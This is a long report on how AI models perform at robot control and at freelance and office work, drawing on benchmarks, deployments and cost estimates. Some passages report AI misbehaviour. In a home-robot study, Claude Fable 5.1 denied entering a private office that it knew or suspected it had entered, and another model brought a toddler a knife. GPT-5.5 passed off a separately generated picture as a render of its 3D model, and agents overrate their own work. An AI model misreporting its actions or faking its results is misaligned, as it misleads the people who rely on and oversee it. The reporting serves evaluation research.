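Lichtenberg describes a proposal by researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two start-ups for sharing the losses when an agent fails. For a job such as writing a report, a third party would hold the agent's fee until the customer had the finished work. For a job that involves the customer's own money, such as exchanging currency, the agent's provider would have to put up collateral first. An insurer could also promise to repay the customer if the agent failed.

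The insurer would need to know how often agents fail. If one in 1,000 currency exchanges of $10,000 lost the whole sum, the insurer would have to charge at least $10 per exchange to break even. If one in 100 did, it would have to charge at least $100. The researchers regard estimating these risks as the main obstacle to their scheme.

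## General-purpose AI in robots, factories and warehouses

An AI agent can order goods, but someone still has to make, pack and carry them. In Andon's shops, people do the physical work. Factories have used robots for decades, but most of them repeat preprogrammed motions and use no general-purpose AI. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024.

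### Three ways to control a robot

A conventional robot arm in a car plant moves to the same points thousands of times a day while a fixture holds each part in the same position. The arm is fast and precise, but engineers must reprogram it for each new product. It will also miss a part that arrives a few centimetres out of place unless an engineer has added sensors and programmed a correction.

Robotics researchers first used language models to plan tasks. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022. When asked to clean up a spill, SayCan's language model would list steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill. It could identify a placemat as a poor substitute for a rag, but it relied on other software to move the robot.

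Movement was the harder problem. In 2023, Google researchers took a model that could already read text and images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action (VLA) model. It takes in a camera image and an instruction and outputs numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper.

Many robots now use both a language model, which decides what to do next, and a VLA model, which carries it out. Google's Gemini Robotics family has one model for movement and another, Gemini Robotics-ER, for reasoning about the scene. Another option since September 2026 is GPT-6 Astra, which can choose the gripper positions itself, although OpenAI did not build it for robots.

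### How a VLA model folds a shirt

*π0.7* (2026) introduces one of the most capable VLA models, developed by Physical Intelligence, a US start-up that makes models for other companies' robots. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 combines Google's four-billion-parameter open language model Gemma 3 with an 860-million-parameter network that produces the movements. The paper explains the process, which for a two-armed robot folding a shirt goes roughly as follows.

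1. Cameras at the front of the robot and on each wrist take pictures. The model also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart, so it has a short memory of what just happened.

2. The model receives the task ("fold the shirt"), the current step ("pick up the left sleeve") and the desired speed and quality. It can also receive a picture of how the shirt should look at the end of the step, which a separate image model generates.

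3. The robot reports the current positions of its joints.

4. The language model processes all of this, and the smaller network turns it into movement. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 target positions.

5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them while the model prepares the next sequence from new pictures. A simple controller drives the motors towards each target.

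Most of the company's robots move through 50 targets a second. Each plan is a sequence of targets lasting one second, and the robot gets a new plan every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Until the next plan arrives, it acts on old images. This hardly matters for a shirt on a table, but an object on a conveyor belt moving at 20 cm a second travels up to 10 cm between plans.

Larger models tend to be slower. The biggest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence keeps its model small, which limits how much general knowledge and reasoning the model can use, and trains it to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

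π0.7 also lacks a sense of touch. Its inputs are pictures, text and joint positions, so it has to judge from the pictures whether a grip is slipping or a plug has caught on the edge of its socket. A person plugging in a cable behind a desk works mostly by feel.

Robot training data is scarce because the internet has few recordings of robot joint movements, compared with trillions of words of text. People usually have to make these recordings by operating a robot by hand. To get more data, Physical Intelligence also trains on failed attempts, recordings of its earlier models at work and videos of people. Each robot recording has labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so that the model can learn from a poor attempt without imitating it. When the robot is working, the company prompts the model for top quality and no mistakes. Without these labels, adding lower-quality recordings could make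 the model worse.

### Unfamiliar kitchens, objects and robots

Robot demonstrations used to be held mostly in the room where the developers had collected the training data. Physical Intelligence began testing its models in new homes with π0.5 in April 2025, and acknowledged that the model was far from perfect. The company tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed far more of these instructions than the earlier models did.

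The model was less successful when it had to work out the steps of a new task. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a planner to give them automatically, and the robot performed about as well with the planner as with the human coach. This required no new movement data, but someone who knew how to do the task had to explain it several times.

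In another test, the model succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from a smaller robot. Ten experienced operators, who also had never folded shirts with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. This fairly compares two ways to control an unfamiliar robot, but a person folding by hand would almost never fail and would probably be much faster.

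There is less evidence about how robots perform over long periods. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence added a form of memory that allows tasks longer than ten minutes. Its earlier model π\*0.6 made espresso for 13 hours in a late 2025 demonstration, which shows endurance at one task in one place. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work at Google in which a humanoid learned from Gemini 4 Argon to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game, which is far more limited than a day's housework.

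### Can a language model plan for a robot?

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the planning half separately, by having a language model direct a robot to deliver butter to someone in an office. The robot, at Andon Labs, was a small wheeled base with a camera and no arms, so it needed no VLA model. The language model could drive it a given distance, turn it, take a photo, look at a map, send the robot to a point on the map and send messages.

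Each model attempted six tasks five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40% of its 30 runs, Claude Opus 4.1 37% and GPT-5 30%. Three people who did not know the building controlled the same robot through a web page and averaged 95%. The gap between the models and the people is too large to be luck, though Gemini completed only one more run than Claude.

In one task, the robot had to notice that the person waiting for the butter had left the spot marked on the map, and ask where they had gone. No model ever did this, while people did it every time. Another task required the robot to wait until the person had taken the butter, but Grok 4 announced its arrival and returned to its charging dock six seconds later. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically to reason about physical scenes, completed 27% of the tasks, fewer than the general Gemini model.

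Some failures were dangerous for the robot. Models sent it towards stairs until they were told in the instructions that it had wheels. Even then, one model drove the robot up to the stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot went over the edge. These models are old, and GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could score very differently.

General-purpose models have quickly improved at writing the software that controls robots. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a robot dog without help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could work alone and was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team at the tasks people had completed. The people were Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise, so professional roboticists would have been a harder comparison.

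Drone-Bench, another Andon benchmark, tests whether a model can make a drone find and follow a person in an office. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* divides the job into five parts: building a 3D map from video, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. Andon's staff wrote their own solution with the help of coding agents, and a model passes a part if its software does at least as well as theirs in simulation.

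Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models tested. In its best runs it passed four of the five parts and reached about 47% of the standard on the fifth, the 3D map. Its average run passed only three parts. On a real drone, its software followed a person more closely than Andon's did, but it flew the drone into a wall it had mapped as a doorway.

The faulty map spoiled the drone's estimate of its position, which spoiled the flight between rooms, so passing four parts out of five did not produce a drone that did four-fifths of the job. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect that the whole job may start to work quite suddenly once a model can build the map.

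### GPT-6 Astra takes the controls

A week after OpenAI released Astra, one of the company's robotics employees posted a video of the model using a robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The arm costs about $150, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra looked at each finished painting and adjusted its next attempt, and by the fifth the bridge was easy to recognise.

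In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) then tested Astra on RoboDojo, a simulation with 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra received three camera views and the positions of both arms, and replied with a target point for a gripper. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra then received new pictures and the gripper's remaining distance from the target. It had no ready-made commands such as "pick up" or "place".

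Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts and ranked above all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% under the same conditions. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, the best specialised model at the time.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| New objects and settings | 30.5% | 11.0% |
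| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead comes entirely from the first two rows. It did best on tasks that required understanding, such as solving an equation with numbered blocks. Astra solved the equation in 40% of attempts, while the best specialised model never did. Astra built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialised model. In one attempt, it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. In a mahjong-based task, Astra picked out the correct tile but never completed the task, while a specialised model completed it in 90% of attempts.

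The comparison with the specialised models slightly favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and the specialised models had none. But GPT-5.5 received the same descriptions, so they can't be the reason for the 25-fold gap between it and Astra.

Astra has scored much higher in other set-ups. *PhysEvo* (2026) lists one called RoboDawn, in which Astra saw one demonstration of each task and completed 47.2%. The demonstration may not explain the higher score, because Zhang and colleagues found that demonstrations made Astra slightly worse in their set-up. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 57.1% of the time on a different simulation with 120 tasks, compared with 28.0% for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. With ten times the budget, Astra reached 69.2%.

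Tests on real robots show the same weakness with precision. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 tries, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) found that Astra succeeded 90% of the time when using a two-armed robot to pick out the right object, against 30% for conventional control software. Toropov works for Toloka, which sells AI training data. A pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) found that Astra reasons and plans well for a two-armed robot, but is limited by how well it carries out the movements, which specialised models still do better.

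Astra is also slow. In the *VICTR* pilot, it planned one to three seconds of movement, waited for the robot to finish, looked again and planned the next piece. On the conveyor belt, which moved at 20 cm a second, an object could travel up to 60 cm during one of those movements, and further while Astra was planning. When Astra controlled a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds.

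Combining the two kinds of model helps with speed and precision. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra chose the target and prepared the grip, then π0.5 took over for the movement. The combination completed 48% of a selection of RoboDojo tasks. It used about 12 million tokens per attempt, down from 23 million when Astra did everything, but still a lot for moving a few objects on a table.

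### Robots at work

The best-known humanoid robot deployment of 2025 was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In November, the Californian robot maker Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours of running time, for a line that built more than 30,000 cars. The robots placed the parts in a fixture, and conventional robot arms welded them.

Those totals come to about 72 parts an hour. Figure's target was to load three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour, so the robots averaged a little more than half that rate. They may have spent some of the time waiting for the line. Figure also aimed for shifts with no human intervention, but that target doesn't show how often people stepped in.

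Agility Robotics reported the same month that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, the plastic boxes that hold goods in warehouses, at a site in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Commercial work there began in mid-2024, so Digit averaged about 200 totes a day. A person moving one a minute would finish that in less than three and a half hours. Neither deployment appears to replace a full shift of workers, but both lasted much longer than a demonstration.

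In 2026, Physical Intelligence's partners used broadly trained models to do work for paying businesses. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot that the start-up Weave Robotics runs at Sea Breeze Cleaners with the π0.6 model. The robot worked by itself 92% of the time. In a separate warehouse trial, a robot with the same model packed 165 items an hour. Both figures come from Physical Intelligence, which did not say how fast people do the same jobs.

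The 92% figure alone doesn't show how much staffing is needed, because that also depends on how the other 8% is spread over the shift. In an eight-hour shift, 8% is about 38 minutes. If those minutes come in one block, a technician could deal with them and leave. If they come as 76 interruptions of 30 seconds, somebody has to be available all day, in person or by remote control.

Since 13 October, outside developers have been able to adapt Physical Intelligence's models with their own data and run them on their own robots. This should produce more evidence from ordinary workplaces, including ones where the robots do badly.

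Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that Elon Musk told investors on 21 October that Tesla had begun early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a line designed to build a million robots a year. At that rate, the line would match all of 2025's worldwide sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, which implies that those sales were below about 8,200, or 1.5% of the number of conventional industrial robots installed in 2024. The line's capacity doesn't indicate how many robots it will build or whether buyers will find work for them.

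Some investors are backing robots that are not humanoid. Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick raised $1.7 billion for Atoms, which builds machines that each do one specialised industrial job. He thinks humanoids suit "low-scale tasks in human environments". Warehouses have also mostly used specialised, non-humanoid robots so far. Amazon passed a million robots in 2025, and most of them are wheeled machines that carry shelves, carts or packages.

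There is no good public evidence that any factory makes goods with a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra in direct control of its machines. Astra's results come from simulations and test benches. Physical Intelligence's models are closer to regular work, since they start out as general language models and can do many tasks, but their best-documented jobs for customers are folding laundry and packing items.

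### What a robot charges per item

A packing robot scheduled for two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, and out of order for a tenth of that time, would work 18,000 hours over five years. At 165 items an hour, the speed of the robot in the warehouse trial, it would pack 2.97 million items. If it cost $100,000 including installation and lasted the five years, the purchase price would come to 3.4 cents an item. Repairs at $10,000 a year would bring the total to about 5 cents.

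A worker who costs the employer $25 an hour and packs at the same speed as the robot costs 15 cents an item. The robot is much cheaper than that if it needs no attendant. If each robot needs its own attendant on the same pay, it costs 20 cents an item, which is more than the worker. With one attendant for every two robots, the cost falls to about 12.6 cents, and the robot is cheaper again.

The worker's speed matters just as much. If the worker packs 330 items an hour, the human cost falls to 7.6 cents per item, and each attendant would have to look after at least six robots before the robots paid off. The $100,000 price and the repair costs are assumptions, but at many other prices, whether the robots pay off would still depend mainly on the worker's speed and the number of robots per attendant.

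Astra is far outside this range. Toropov paid about $5 for each attempt, so at a success rate of 90%, each correct result cost about $5.56, excluding the cost of the robot. Astra would be cheaper only if the $25-an-hour worker took more than 13 minutes to pick out an object.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the whole US economy. It estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, which take up 34% of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Some of these robots need a workplace built around them, such as an assembly line. Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

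Welding shows why robots can do 74% of physical tasks but are cheaper than people for only 0.3%. A robot can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing the welder, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study behind these figures. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots already compete on price, because they can do 97% of the work and the employer does not need to keep a person for the rest.

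Anthropic calculates that the competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices follow past trends. Prices have fallen by about 3% a year, which compounds to roughly 70% over 40 years. At 10% a year, the same reduction would take less than 12 years. A 20% price cut today would raise the competitive share to only 0.8%.

Better software can also make robots cheaper to use. If it doubled a robot's speed, the purchase cost per item would halve, which would take 23 years of price cuts at the past rate. The 40-year forecast is therefore reasonable if only the hardware improves, but probably too long if models keep improving as they did in 2026. Regulation and customers' preferences could still limit the use of robots after they became cheap enough.

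### How fast could this change?

A good deal of recent evidence supports the people who expect rapid progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that leading models completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks on another robot simulation, LIBERO. By the autumn, Astra led a public leaderboard of specialised models, and within weeks a better set-up had doubled its score. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, said that switching his team's software to Astra raised its scores on all its benchmarks to about 99% overnight. His team ran the model inside Nvidia's own software, so the result does not contradict the much lower RoboDojo scores. It does suggest that the scaffold matters as much for robots as for office work.

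徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, reports that Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, called not believing enough in AI his biggest mistake. Wang expects robots to be able to tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He has an interest in making this forecast because Unitree sells robots, but he is also conceding that a model his company did not train can do what the industry has spent years working on.

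OpenAI plans to build a humanoid and demonstrate it in 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). The same article reports that most people at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, expected general and specialised models to share the work. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and far too large to run on board a robot. A robot that depends on a distant data centre would also need a small local model in case the connection failed.

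Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot and a former MIT professor, argued in a September 2025 essay that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity from videos of people at work, because videos don't record what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He also warned that full-size walking robots are dangerous when they fall, and advised people to stay at least three metres away from them.

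Results since then support Brooks on fine work. Astra can work out what to do with a puzzle piece but usually can't fit it in, and the specialised models also do badly on many precise tasks. But π0.7 folds shirts and peels vegetables without a sense of touch, so cameras can replace touch to a greater extent than one might have guessed. Brooks's objection would be much weaker if a model using only cameras could reliably insert plugs, thread screws and handle soft packaging at a worker's speed, but no published test comes close to showing this.

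Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of predictions about household robots, and the record gives reason for doubt. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister promised a robot in every Korean home by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues still think the evidence is better this time, because the same model can now be used across different settings, robots and tasks.

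Bhamidipaty and colleagues' own experiment is a reason to be careful about using such robots at home. They put five recent Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but in the simulation Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The situations were chosen to provoke failures, which would be far rarer in real homes. Many failures happened because the model did not understand its surroundings, and a robot that can't tell what it has picked up is unsafe even if it would give the right answer in writing.

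## Freelance projects and office assignments

Video editors, draughtsmen and graphic designers deliver files, so an AI agent could in principle do their whole job without a robot. Freelance platforms such as Upwork divide such work into projects with a written brief, a price and a result that the client accepts or rejects. Researchers can therefore give an agent the same brief and judge whether the client would have paid for its work.

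Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%. Models score far higher on tests made of shorter office assignments. Much of the difference comes from what the agent is given and how strictly people grade the result.

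### Where the projects come from

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells training data and tests for AI models, built the index. They hired 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 per project. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after checking and cleaning. The projects cover 23 fields, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, audio production, game development and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished result.

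Based on the professionals' reports, the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few very large jobs pull these averages up. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Altogether, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

The choice of projects biases the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, and that omission makes the index understate how much of the freelance market a model could handle. But they also left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting weeks to see whether it succeeded, such as improving a website's search ranking, and much of that would probably be harder for agents.

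Each project's brief contains everything needed to do the job, which real clients' briefs often don't. On the other hand, the agents in the 2025 tests were told not to ask questions and got no client feedback on a first draft.

Human professionals score 100% because the index includes only human results that a reasonable client would accept. A second freelancer attempting the same 240 briefs would surely fail some of them, though the index does not measure how many. The gap between a model and a typical freelancer is therefore smaller than the gap between the model's score and 100%.

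### One project from brief to verdict

In one of the architecture projects, a client wants a new bathroom and a furniture plan for an apartment. The agent gets a scanned official floor plan, photos of the bathroom and some extra measurements. It has to deliver three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic pictures, a board showing the materials, and the 3D model used to make the pictures. It also has to draw six furniture layouts, pick one as final, and add plans to that one for the lighting, the electrical outlets, the floor finishes and the installation of the toilet. The full delivery is roughly 30 files.

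The work has to happen in a certain order:

1. The agent reads the scanned plan, which gives each room's number and its area in square metres. One of the images with extra measurements shows a door between the living room and the veranda.

2. It redraws the plan to scale as a clean technical drawing.

3. It builds a 3D model of the bathroom from the measurements and places the toilet where the client has marked.

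4. It produces the pictures from that model.

5. It arranges the furniture six ways and gives the important dimensions in feet and inches, although the original plan is metric.

6. It draws the technical plans for the final layout.

A mistake in the second step affects much of the later work. If the agent draws a 4-metre wall as 3.8 metres, a row of cupboards that would fit in the apartment won't fit on any of the six layouts. The agent could correct the drawing and redo the rest, but only if it checks its work against the measurements.

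The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares three newer AI models' attempts at this project. The floor plans became more accurate and the 3D models more detailed from one AI model to the next, and Claude Fable 5's were the best. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture separately with an image generator, and its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface materials.

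The picture didn't show the room in the model, so nobody could use the model to check whether the basin fits or to see the same design from another angle. A client who looked only at the picture might still be pleased with it. The center published three Fable 5 results, including this one, and considers none of them good enough to accept as finished work. Another was a redesigned engagement ring, where the picture looked much better than earlier AI models' attempts but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

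### How people judge the results

Three trained evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. They hold the AI to the standard of the professional's actual work, so the AI's result is allowed a small flaw if the professional's has one. They can stop as soon as they find a fault that makes the work unusable. In 2025, an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average.

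Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But almost every project failed, and two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would still agree about 94% of the time. Two further checks provide better evidence. The researchers rechecked every result that the evaluators had accepted, and two of the researchers regraded 50 comparisons and found no wrongly rejected results. However, a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time.

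The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge that opens and inspects the files. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then used it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models well, but its acceptance rates for the new ones were two to three times the human rates.

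The bathroom picture helps explain the error, because to catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around it, and agents are still weak at using such programs. An AI judge therefore tends to miss the same faults an AI worker would miss in its own results. This may also inflate scores on other tests that use AI judges, especially where the work is visual. It is less of a concern where the judge only has to check a number against a known answer.

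### From six projects to 38

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the score of each model. The table converts some of them into numbers of projects.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0, the leader in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
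| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) both report 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later and have no published scores yet, so the index probably understates what the best models can do now.

The differences between the older models are mostly too small to mean much. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, differ by one project. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 18 projects, which is hard to explain by chance. If the 240 projects are a fair sample of similar work, Fable 5's true rate is probably between 12% and 21%.

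The agents also had much more time and better resources in 2026. In the 2025 tests, the computer-use agent had one hour by default, and model costs never exceeded $30 per project. By July 2026, an agent could work for up to 24 hours on a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip when needed. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The models ran in Codex or Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, with an added tool for clicking and typing in other programs.

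The center also found it especially useful to add a second agent that acts as a demanding client, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The second agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then revises until the second accepts the work or the money runs out.

No older model on the leaderboard has a score with all these improvements, so the scores can't show how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from the models themselves. Scaffolds made little absolute difference in 2025. GPT-5 completed four projects with typed commands and two with a mouse and keyboard. But a model that can complete almost none of the projects has little to gain from a better scaffold. Comparing the three newest models is more informative because they all had the new conditions, and Fable 5 still completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8.

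A model's score can also differ from the share of the money it would have earned. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those six were mostly small jobs, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set.

### Why agents failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators gave in roughly 400 evaluations from 2025. Some results had several faults, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

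| Fault | Share of AI results |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Files that contradict each other | 14.8% |

Many of these faults were obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had ordered one of eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures from a few basic shapes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Some made web games that worked but looked amateurish.

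In 2025, agents succeeded mostly at jobs where they could produce the result with code or by calling an image or audio generator. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and designed Halloween adverts for a recipe site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built an interactive chart of world happiness data that evaluators accepted.

Unlike on coding tasks, a model's success rate does not fall as the projects get longer. The kind of work matters more. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models still fail at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing recorded music, but complete in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

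As the crude faults disappear, the remaining ones are harder to find. Mollick makes this point about Claude Fable 5.2, whose weaknesses he no longer sees as simple errors or invented facts. A client can reject an empty file in seconds, but may not notice that a ring's prongs are badly designed unless they are a jeweller.

### What an accepted project costs

A client who uses an agent pays for the failures as well as the successes. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project, each accepted result would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a project done by a professional. The true cost is lower, because the center chose a limit that most projects would not reach. At an average of $50 per project, an accepted result would cost about $320, which is less than the average professional price but more than the median of $200.

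The time spent on checking has fallen much further. At a 2.5% success rate, someone has to check 40 results on average to find one that is good enough. At 11.4 minutes each, this takes 7.6 hours, or two-thirds of the time a professional needs for the median project. At 15.8%, it takes about 72 minutes. A client would probably need longer, because the evaluators had a finished professional result to compare with the AI's work and a client would not.

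These averages assume that the client gives every project to the agent. A client who knows that models are good at separating vocals and bad at floor plans could delegate only the vocal work, and would have a much higher success rate. An agent could therefore already be the cheaper choice for some kinds of work, even with an overall automation rate of 16%.

### Shorter assignments and much higher scores

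OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine industries. Experienced professionals wrote its tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, based on their own work. Mercor's APEX-Agents, released in January 2026, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It belongs to the same family of benchmarks as the accounting test on which the best models could not reliably close a company's books.

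GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the turn of 2026, has scores on all three tests. It is old compared with the newest models, but its results show how much a score depends on the test.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | One assignment and the files for it | A request and a simulated office full of documents and messages | A client's brief and input files |
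| Time a professional needs | About 7 hours on average | 1–2 hours | 28.9 hours on average |
| How the work is graded | Professionals compare it blind with a colleague's | A model checks it against a list, and it must meet every point | People judge whether a client would accept it |
| GPT-5.2's score | 70.9% | 23% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.2 looks as good as a professional at most office work in the first column and almost useless in the last. The tests may have used different settings for how long the model reasons, but this can hardly explain a gap of 68 points.

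GPT-5.2 did much worse on APEX-Agents than on GDPval even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, so length isn't the main reason scores differ between benchmarks. APEX-Agents makes the agent find the right files among many irrelevant ones, while GDPval provides them at the start. APEX-Agents is also graded more strictly, because a result fails if it misses one point. To win a comparison on GDPval, a result only has to be at least as good as one person's work, which may contain mistakes.

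The type of product adds another difficulty in the Remote Labor Index, whereas GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that models are close to human level on tasks such as writing, web research and administration. They argue that this performance shows how much AI could help people in many jobs, but not whether it could take over whole projects.

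Newer tests are designed to be harder in other ways. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives agents 50 tax cases with 1,789 files, and the clients may not know what they need to ask. In one case, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly answered that both dates meet this condition but did not mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027.

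The agent's answer omits a deadline that a good accountant would mention without being asked. If the sale fell through and Anna waited a year for a better offer, the omission could leave her with a large tax bill. Every statement in the answer could still be correct, and a grader who checked only whether it addressed Anna's question would give it full marks.

GDPval weights industries by their share of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think this is a mistake, because the most expensive models aren't worth their price for many ordinary tasks. Kan and colleagues, who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, have their own test of 206 tasks in fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and finance. This is a reasonable way to follow the best models, but it is less useful for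 judging how much of an ordinary office worker's job AI can do.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx in November 2026, despite weak results in software engineering. Kan and colleagues describe Claude Fable 5.2 as clever but expensive. Also that November, Epoch AI found Fable 5.2 far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work.

### Epoch AI tries to hand over its work

In all these tests, someone has already defined the task and collected the material, which can be a large part of the work in an actual job. A researcher asked to "look into chip prices" must decide which question is worth answering, remember what colleagues found last year, and know which sources the institute trusts. A model could therefore do well on self-contained assignments and still be unable to replace the person who normally receives them.

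Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give further reasons why high benchmark scores have not led to equally large economic effects. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Their designers usually set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what an employer would accept. Developers also sometimes train their models for a particular test.

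Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes another approach. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave AI agents tasks from his own job. They failed every task, although he expected this to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI then expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports, which cover five kinds of work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and research planning. The models have to gather context and use tools, and people grade the results by the standards they apply to employees.

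In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples.

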